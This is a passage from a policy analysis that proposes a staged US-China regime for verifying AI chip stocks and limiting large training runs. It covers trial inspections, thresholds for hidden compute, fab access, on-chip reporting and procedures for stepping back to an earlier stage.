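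Washington would still learn from the totals themselves how scarce China's chips are, so Beijing would want something in return, such as a first delivery of memory. The two sides could conveniently include the exchange in the action plan for relations that Xinhua says the leaders agreed to draw up in Shenzhen.

**Trial inspections.** A trial at one site in each country would test the inspection procedure. Inspectors would learn how long it takes to count the chips in a Huawei SuperPoD, which cables they need to reach and how much a host must hide from view. Mistakes in the trial would do much less harm than mistakes in a national programme. A sceptic in Congress could rightly object that one visit to a site chosen by the host proves nothing about the rest of the country.

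**Limiting training.** Hidden chips are the most serious problem for this stage. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could combine for one large training run. Eight such sites with H100-class chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if they worked together efficiently. Each would use about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

The governments could respond by setting the first limit high and lowering it as their counts improved. The lowest limit they can verify depends on how much computing power might be hidden. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-designed chips is uncertain by 540,000 H100e. If that much computing power were hidden and used together, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 30% utilisation, so without a better count, a limit of 10²⁷ would be slightly too low to verify. Reducing the uncertainty to 39,000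 H100e would make a limit of 10²⁶ verifiable. Smuggled Nvidia chips add to the uncertainty, so the count in the first stage would have to include them.

If the arrangement included fab inspections, China could object that it would be opening SMIC, its only large maker of advanced logic dies, while TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stayed closed to Chinese inspectors. Access to TSMC's Arizona site and counts of Nvidia chips arriving at American data centres would only partly make up for that, so Beijing could reasonably withhold some of SMIC's process details in return.

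The margin of error would also be contentious, because 39,000 H100e is 4.4% of Huawei's output for 2026 but only 0.17% of Nvidia's. If American factories could not meet a 0.17% margin, the two sides would need a looser one or closer checks on where the chips went.

**Requiring features.** By 2030 the off-chip checks might be working well, and both governments could object to adding new circuits that might contain backdoors. The case for the circuits is stronger if the limit on training has to fall a long way. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more at lower limits, because more owners would have enough chips to exceed them. Chips that report their own work would let the same number of inspectors cover more sites. If the limit stayed at 10²⁶ operations, the governments might reasonably skip this stage.

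The sequence also needs a way to return to an earlier stage. A government that noticed a discrepancy during inspections could send a notice through the incident channel agreed in September, and the other could have 30 days to explain. Without a good explanation, the two sides would return to the previous stage and suspend any benefits tied to the later one. The channel's published terms cover only AI incidents, so the governments would have to extend them to missing chips.
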